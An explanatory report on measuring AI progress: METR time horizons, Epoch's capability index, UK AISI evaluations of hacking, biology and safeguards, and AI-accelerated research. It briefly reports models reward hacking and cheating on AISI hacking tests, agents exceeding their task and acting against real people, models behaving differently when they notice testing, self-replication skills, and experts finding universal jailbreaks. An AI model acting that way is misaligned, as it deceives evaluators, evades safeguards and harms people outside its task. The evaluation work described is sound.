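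AI companies don't learn of most incidents involving their products, and fear of liability gives them a reason to keep quiet about the ones they do. For example, someone who loses money to a cloned voice will probably go to a bank or the police, who may not be able to tell which company's software made the recording.

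## Since March 2025: capability measured by the length of tasks

In early 2025, language models were beating experts on exam questions but could not reliably do the job of a remote executive assistant. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, thought this was due more to the length of real jobs than to missing knowledge. Models could usually manage a single step but often failed at stringing many together. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) therefore proposed sorting tasks by how long they take skilled people and finding the length at which a model starts to fail, called its time horizon. Because the time horizon is measured in minutes or hours rather than as a percentage, researchers can calculate how long it takes to double.

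### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For times of 2, 4 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 16, or about 5 hours, while the ordinary average is about 7.3 hours.

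Kwa, Barnes and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks in the original paper. People need at most 30 seconds for 66 of them, between one minute and 30 hours for 97, and at least eight hours for the remaining seven, which are AI research problems.

METR then gives the same tasks to a model, along with software that lets it run commands and use tools. The model gets six independent attempts at each task, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. This process takes at least one or two weeks per model.

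Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = H, p(t) = 1/2. The logarithm of the odds of success, ln[p/(1 − p)], equals −β(ln t − ln H), which is a straight line when plotted against ln t. Fitting the model finds the H and β that best match the observed successes and failures.

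Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, makes a convenient example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon as just 27 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (27/289)^β must equal 1/4, and

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58

The rest of the curve follows:

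| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. It is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work on its own, but models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks close to its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

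Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar when the main problem with these systems is reliability. The example supports him on practical use. If the same curve held for very short tasks, Opus 4.5 would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could determine the result. But the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice between them matters much less for measuring a trend than for deciding what to delegate to a model.

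### The trend and its first revision

To estimate the rate of progress, METR plots the logarithm of H against each model's release date and fits a straight line through the models that set records. Two points are enough to see the arithmetic. On METR's revised figures, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later:

T = 9 months × ln 2 / ln(320/60) ≈ 3.7 months

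Kwa and colleagues originally estimated slower growth, with horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019, though growth might have sped up in 2024.

In January 2026 METR revised the series. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because the description was confusing or the scoring had errors. This raised the total from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also switched to testing software developed by Britain's AI Security Institute.

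METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. Some of the others were no longer available from their developers, some would have needed heavily modified testing software, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR did not re-estimate GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the revised trend before 2023 still depends on the old measurements.

The 14 models that took both sets of tasks show that the new tasks tilted the trend:

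| Model | Horizon on the original tasks | Horizon on the revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, so the trend line became steeper. The change of software explains little of this. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, the models' horizons barely differed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different quantity.

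A doubling time of T days multiplies the horizon by 2^(365/T) in a year. In these terms the revision looks larger:

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Original | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17-fold |

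The two estimates of the doubling time since 2023 are statistically compatible, with 95% intervals of 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days. But over three years, the first implies that horizons will grow about 100-fold and the second about 330-fold. The choice of starting date affects the result even more than the choice of tasks.

After the revision, METR had still timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates are 50% too high, a model that has just become good enough to attempt such tasks will seem to have a horizon 1.5 times its real one. At a doubling time of 131 days, that equals 77 days of progress. Because only recent models can attempt these tasks, the error would look like an acceleration.

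### Running out of hard tasks

The method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A horizon of 5 hours would have made Opus 4.6 slightly worse than GPT-5.2, while 66 hours would have meant that horizons were doubling every 17 days.

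The fitted curve shows why the upper limit is so loose. Suppose that the success rate falls with task length as it did for Opus 4.5, and that the test includes five tasks of 30 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon should complete about two of them (41%), and a model with a 64-hour horizon about three (61%). A fourfold difference in horizon would therefore change the expected result by only about one task.

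*You're gonna need a bigger boat* is right that METR's series can show a trend over several years but not over a few months. It slightly overstates the problem when it argues that the intervals are too wide to tell apart even models that plainly differ, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later. The intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and when two models are tested on the same tasks, much of that uncertainty affects both and cancels in the comparison.

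When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus pointed out that the model's horizon at 80% success was about four hours, well below that limit. Switching to the 80% horizon would have kept the test usable for perhaps another eight months, if horizons kept doubling every four months.

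METR also doesn't test every model. As of May 2026, it had published no results for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. It warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable systems. The main chart covers only models that the public can use.

### Unrealistic tasks and a small circle of testers

The most thorough criticism of the measure is Nathan Witkin's Transformer article *Against the METR graph*. He thinks we can learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or endanger humanity.

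Witkin's first complaint is that the tasks don't resemble real work. He takes much of his evidence from Kwa and colleagues, who themselves listed five ways the tasks differ from it. A program can score every task, the model doesn't have to deal with other agents, resources are seldom scarce, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the environment changes only when the model changes it. They also rated the longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result.

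METR largely accepts the description. On its website, it says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than economically valuable work, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. The tasks come with all the necessary information, so METR's comparison is with what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in that time, not what someone who has worked on the project for years could do. Measurements of real work inside AI companies also imply far shorter horizons. Ramez Naam bases a separate critique on these measurements in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

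These are good reasons not to equate a 12-hour horizon with 12 hours of an employee's work. They matter less for the growth rate if performance improves as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones, and other fields offer some evidence on that. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (2025) estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks and found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. But the rates differed widely, and the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. Government testers have since measured time horizons for hacking.

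The second complaint, made by Witkin, is that it is unscientific to generalise to all software engineers from the few people METR timed, who came from one social circle. For HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks, METR recruited 140 testers, mainly through its employees' professional networks. The time horizon study used 286 of their successful attempts, about three per task.

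He also objects that the testers were paid by the hour and so had a reason to work slowly. They received $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. If a task took people four hours on average, a tester on $75 an hour earned a bonus of half the hourly rate times that average, or $150, for completing it, and another $300 for being the fastest. Working an extra hour earned $75 but could cost the tester the $300 bonus, so the incentive was mixed. The incentive to work slowly was strongest for testers who could tell that they wouldn't be the fastest.

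METR's published answer is that its testers are skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR agrees that the recorded times are probably longer than an expert who already knows the project would need. That doesn't answer the objection about a narrow sample. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, has since tested how much such errors could matter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) recalculates the horizons, allowing for failed human attempts, the small number of timings and tasks that nobody completed.

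The horizon estimates were sensitive to measurement error and method, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The difference makes sense once the error is written as a formula. Suppose the recorded time for a task is c × tᵞ, where t is the true time. A measured horizon H′ is then related to the true one by

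ln H′ = ln c + γ ln H

The constant c is a proportional bias, so only γ affects the measured doubling time. If slow work inflated the times of long tasks more than those of short ones, so that γ was 1.2, a measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true one of 1.2 × 131 ≈ 157 days.

METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short and make growth look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias, but METR has the data to do so.

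Witkin's third objection, which may be harder to dismiss, is that models may have seen solutions to some of the tasks in training. About a third of HCAST's tasks have published solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 groups of tasks that the study used. Eleven had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks were public but the solutions weren't. If newer models have memorised more of the answers than older ones, the trend looks steeper than it should, by an amount nobody has measured.

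Witkin's conclusion is still too sweeping. The chart is good evidence that models have improved very quickly at self-contained software tasks with checkable answers, but weak evidence about most other work.

### The November 2026 update

In its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tried to address both the shortage of hard tasks and the tidiness of its tasks. It tested public models on abilities that would help to automate AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added some tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones and others that were more open-ended.

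*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying figures from The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. Press reports compared this doubling time with an earlier figure of four months, which matches the January revision rather than METR's original estimate of seven months.

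The difference between four months and 3.6 means little, because the new figure of about 110 days falls inside the January interval of 107 to 161 and the tasks have changed again. The new figure does count against a prediction that growth would slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the January revision, had put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the outcome, and could not keep doing so once this took up a large share of their computing budgets. By November 2026 the reported trend had not slowed.

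Models did less well on the tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming and mathematics, so one would expect slower progress on judgement. Sayash Kapoor, who has long argued that adoption will set the pace of AI's effects, was not surprised by the result and welcomed the more creative tests. The tests are too new to show how fast judgement is improving, because METR would have to repeat them with later models under the same scoring. That may be difficult, because researchers' standards may shift after they have read dozens of mediocre evaluation designs, whereas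 a program can score a thousand attempts at a programming task in the same way.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's alternative needs no human timings. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the statistical approach. It borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its simplest form,

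expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The curve has the same shape as METR's. In METR's version, people's working time supplies the difficulty of a task. Here the computer infers the difficulty of each benchmark from the models' scores, while it also infers the capability of each model.

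An invented example shows how this links tests. Suppose that a is 0.1 for two benchmarks, and that model A scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so A's capability is 1/0.1 = 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and, by the same reasoning, 10 points below the hard one's. Model B never took the easy benchmark but scores 50% on the hard one, so its capability equals the hard benchmark's difficulty. That puts B 10 points above A and 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty, and the formula predicts that B would have scored 88% on the easy benchmark.

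Epoch AI estimates all the values together from many models and tests, so the index can continue when a benchmark saturates, unlike the record on GLUE and SuperGLUE. Because the approach doesn't assume that capability grows at any particular rate, it is suitable for looking for accelerations.

The scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 100 points to every C and every D leaves C − D, and therefore the predicted scores, unchanged. A model at 150 is therefore not twice as capable as one at 75, and the index can't have a doubling time. Its growth is measured in points per year. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, puts Epoch AI's estimate at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The difference could mean that OpenAI was moving faster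 than the field, that the whole field sped up later in the period, or that the two versions use different tests.

Naam cites a rule of thumb for converting between the two measures. Among the models METR has tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year,

14 / 5 = 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days

METR's figure was 131. The match is partly circular, so it is weaker confirmation than it appears. The five-point rule comes from comparing the two measures on METR's own sample of models, and if both measures rose steadily over the same period, converting one into the other must produce roughly the same trend.

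*General capability and capabilities generally* points out that developers train their models with popular benchmarks in mind, so the 2024 acceleration in both the index and the time horizon could come from a flaw shared by both measures. The essay compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not represent the same gain in ability as the step from 85 to 100, because the spacing depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

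Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but Epoch AI cautions that all three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, but it could easily have missed a change there, because that test gives models no external tools and Epoch AI had only about a year of its results from before the new training methods.

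### Scoring in dollars

Neither the index nor the time horizon accounts for the cost of running a model. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has explained why this could mislead. If horizons and the cost of reaching them both triple every year, AI stays as expensive relative to human workers as before. But if costs grow faster than horizons, the best systems become less competitive even as their horizons lengthen, because part of the progress comes from spending more on each attempt.

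In a technical note of July 2026, METR compared several ways of putting people and machines on one scale, and argued that money suits this better than time. One measure in the note asks how much cash would be as good as having the AI system:

U(0, −x̂) = max U(s(x), x)

U is the benefit to the user, which depends on the result and on the money spent, and s(x) is the result the system achieves for x dollars. The right-hand side is the benefit at the best possible budget. On the left-hand side, the user gets no result but receives x̂ dollars. For example, a user might be willing to pay $2,500 for each 1% improvement in a program. If the system can deliver a 1% improvement for $400 or a 1.2% improvement for $1,200, the net gains are $2,100 and $1,800, so the system is worth $2,100 to that user.

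Other users would value the improvement differently, so METR also wanted a measure based on what people would charge for the same result. This is the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI system stops being better value than human workers. An invented case shows how it works:

| Budget | Improvement by AI | Improvement by people |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
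| $2,500 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| $5,000 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The AI system makes quick progress and then gets stuck, while people improve the program steadily. The two make equal progress when $2,500 is spent on each, and this amount is called the expenditure horizon. With a larger budget, hiring people produces a better program.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about $2,500 of work and computing for each 1% reduction in training time, and that AI systems had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best system therefore stopped making useful progress after an improvement of about 1.3%, while a system at $0 was never better value than people. The Decoder called the results underwhelming but noted that the newest models could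 change them.

The speedrun has no maximum score, so the measure won't saturate as a fixed set of tasks does. But the speedrun gets harder as contestants use up the easy improvements. If next year people have to spend $5,000 for each 1% improvement, a system that still delivers 1.3% will have a horizon of about $6,500, twice today's, without having become more capable. A price cut by an AI company could also raise the horizon, so a series in dollars would have to record wages, computing prices and the state of the contest alongside each result.

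## Since December 2025: government test results on dangerous abilities and safeguards

METR's main chart leaves out models the public can't use, and it doesn't cover safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in November 2023, can study both because AI companies let it test some models before release and attack their safeguards. For two years it shared its results mainly with officials and the companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public account of how the results had changed across more than 30 models.

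### Access by agreement

AISI connects to models over the internet much as a business customer would, but sometimes before release or with different safeguards from the public version. It had begun testing models before release by February 2024. The report doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't check its results against anyone else's. AISI promised regular editions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, but it had not listed a second by late November 2026.

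No law requires companies to take part. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which AISI's director told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI's access resumed after 17 days.

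A 17-day delay hardly matters in a series that covers years, but leaving out the most capable model of its time can make progress seem to stall.

In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone far beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and reconsidered how it designs the tests. Models tested under the new rules may score lower simply because they can look up less.

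### Hacking, chemistry and biology

A model usually attempts each of AISI's tasks ten times. Its score is the average success rate across tasks, and the standard error is

SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the success rates on individual tasks and n is the number of tasks. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, to take invented figures, the standard error would be eight points.

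The hacking tasks have four levels of difficulty, and the report's best-known result concerns the second, "apprentice":

| Date | Best success rate so far on apprentice tasks |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Under 9% |
| Early 2024 | Just over 10% |
| Late 2025 | 50% |

AISI sometimes describes the rise as starting from 9% and sometimes from 10%. The figures are consistent because both come from a single line tracking the best model so far, read at different dates. The difference is probably too small to mean anything. The meaning of "apprentice" is less clear, because the report defines the level as less than one year of experience in its summary and as one to three years in its glossary. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model to complete any of its expert tasks, which typically require at least ten years of experience.

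For chemistry and biology, AISI wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each and gave them to people with doctorates or equivalent experience. These experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. AISI reports the models' scores relative to theirs. In biology, models were 40% below the experts in 2022 and up to 60% above them in 2025, which in absolute terms is

2022: 0.38 × (1 − 0.4) ≈ 23%

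2025: 0.38 × (1 + 0.6) ≈ 61%

A model that is "60% better than experts" still gets about four questions in ten wrong. On troubleshooting questions about experiments that had gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best models scored about 83%, almost 90% higher. That leaves little room to measure further progress. Language models grade the troubleshooting answers, and AISI is still working out how to validate this grading.

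AISI also tests skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such tasks. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. The tasks are simplified. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy and keep it running.

AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that reasoned openly about deliberately doing badly. It found none, though a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. Models can also raise their scores by cheating, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

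### How long a safeguard holds

AISI measures a model's safeguards by how long an expert tester needs to find a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets the model to answer many kinds of requests it should refuse. For requests about biological misuse, finding one took ten minutes on one system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later.

Few other public measurements like this exist because companies publish different safety tests, and outsiders who attack a commercial model risk losing their accounts. AISI had the companies' cooperation and could apply the same measure to several of them. A measure in hours also has no upper limit, unlike a percentage score.

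But only two systems lie behind the rise from minutes to hours. The usual formula gives a doubling time for them:

T = 6 months × ln 2 / ln 42 ≈ 1.1 months

That number is unreliable. AISI doesn't say whether the same company made both systems, and it also found two recent models whose safeguards took very different amounts of time to defeat on the same kind of request. The same calculation with another pair could show no progress or a decline. AISI says that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and types of misuse are measured. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and usually finds them much more easily outside biology.

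More capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks resistance depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

Hours of expert time may not remain a stable measure, because they are comparable only while experts have the same tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that worked against the best-defended systems.

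Safeguards also do little on open-weight models, because users can download the weights and easily remove the safeguards. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap persists, even an excellent filter on a closed model will delay public access to similar hacking abilities by only a few months.

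### The doubling time for hacking

AISI also applies METR's time-horizon method to its hacking tasks. It has timed experts on more than a third of them and uses experts' estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year.

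Some of that difference may come from the choice of dates. The Trends Report's eight-month figure, which AISI called an upper bound, comes from a chart that starts in early 2023. The 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

The later estimate doesn't depend on any single model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. An outside group, Lyptus Research, tested ten security professionals and got a similar figure of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

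In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI said it couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a new trend. Two models that arrived at about the same time are too little evidence to tell, and the test had few tasks hard enough for them. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The upper limits of the estimates were therefore very uncertain, as with METR's test of Opus 4.6.

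There was a further complication. To keep results comparable, AISI limits each attempt in this series to 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, shows what happens with a limit of 50 million:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of the leading models, at 80% success | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |
| Growth rate for models of the past year | Baseline | About 60% faster |

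If the doubling time at the lower token limit were 4.7 months, a growth rate 60% higher would shorten it to 4.7 / 1.6 ≈ 2.9 months. A low limit understates the ability of newer models more than that of older ones, because it cuts off longer tasks first, since they need more tokens, and because newer models make better use of a large budget.

Neither limit gives the true rate, but results under the lower one are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. In a later AISI test, a typical run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens and cost $168. At that price per token, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $6.

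### From a simulated network to a real one

The later test was Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had spent five months building the network, and according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), models solved it the first time AISI used it.

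Zero Energy went from too hard to too easy in one step, so it shows that the newer models passed a threshold but not how far beyond it they are. AISI nevertheless said there was no evidence that the acceleration in hacking ability would slow. That warning is reasonable given the results since April, though they don't yet provide a new doubling time.

The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most companies.

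On the other hand, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted that many real networks are probably less secure than Zero Energy. He also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The models might have done better with a bigger budget or a human partner, and AISI didn't test how much the models would help a human attacker.

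### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, the equivalent question is whether a model that answers questions well can help an untrained person do the laboratory work. AISI found that non-experts with access to a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol (a set of laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This result doesn't show whether they could carry out the protocol.

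*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the practical part. Luca Righetti, who had estimated how much AI might raise the risk of an epidemic, was a senior author. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned each person access to either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

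The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many would complete the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy.

| | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
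| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no significant difference to the main result. The difference in growing cells was not quite significant (p = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

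The trial was too small to rule out an important effect, because only nine people completed the central tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 400 people per group, by the usual sample-size formula.

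Still, access to leading models did not make most novices competent, even though such models were already beating experts on AISI's biology questions. The question-and-answer scores alone therefore don't show how much a model helps novices in practice. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, whereas AISI reports that heavier users succeeded more often in its own laboratory studies. None of these studies randomly assigned how much each person used a model, so keenness or skill could explain either finding.

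The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The newest models available to participants, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out only in the trial's last weeks. Some failures came from the models' mistakes, such as wrong DNA sequences in the assembly task, and later models may well make fewer of them. Clumsy handling of cells is harder to correct through a chat window. Participants may also have become better at using AI since then. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The trial also didn't cover everything a real attacker would need to do, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to find materials or combine the steps into one project.

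With about 400 people per group, each new trial in a series of such trials would take roughly 800 novices and another eight weeks in the laboratory.

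## 2026: measurements from inside the AI companies

AI companies use their own models heavily, and much of that use goes into building the next ones. Their engineers have models write code, monitor training runs and diagnose failed experiments. If this speeds up research, better models arrive sooner and may speed it up further. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs its own successor without human help.

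### Why the speed of research matters

Suppose a capability index rises by 12 points a year and a dangerous ability lies 24 points ahead. At that rate, the ability is two years away. If AI has already doubled the pace to 24 points a year, the ability is one year away. If the pace doubles again after the first 12 points, the ability is nine months away, because the first 12 points take six months and the next 12 take three. AI may speed up its own development much less than in this invented example, because good ideas may get harder to find and experiments need chips, which code can't replace. But anyone who extends an old trend without knowing how large this effect is could badly misjudge how much time is left.

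*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saw new dangers in the faster pace of AI development and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the pace determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow. He also said that most of the research happens inside the companies, which is why outsiders struggle to measure the pace. Outsiders can test a model only after its release, and they can't tell from its score whether the developer used more chips, hired more people or got more help from AI.

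### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The work required the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

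The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training computation, training efficiency over time, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive and excluded some topics from the interviews.

The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025:

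r = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

The index's arbitrary zero doesn't affect this ratio. METR estimated r at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, meaning Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously had in two. The ratio assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, which nobody has established.

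Other ways of doing the calculation gave different answers:

| Estimate | Current pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published estimate, with the model Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
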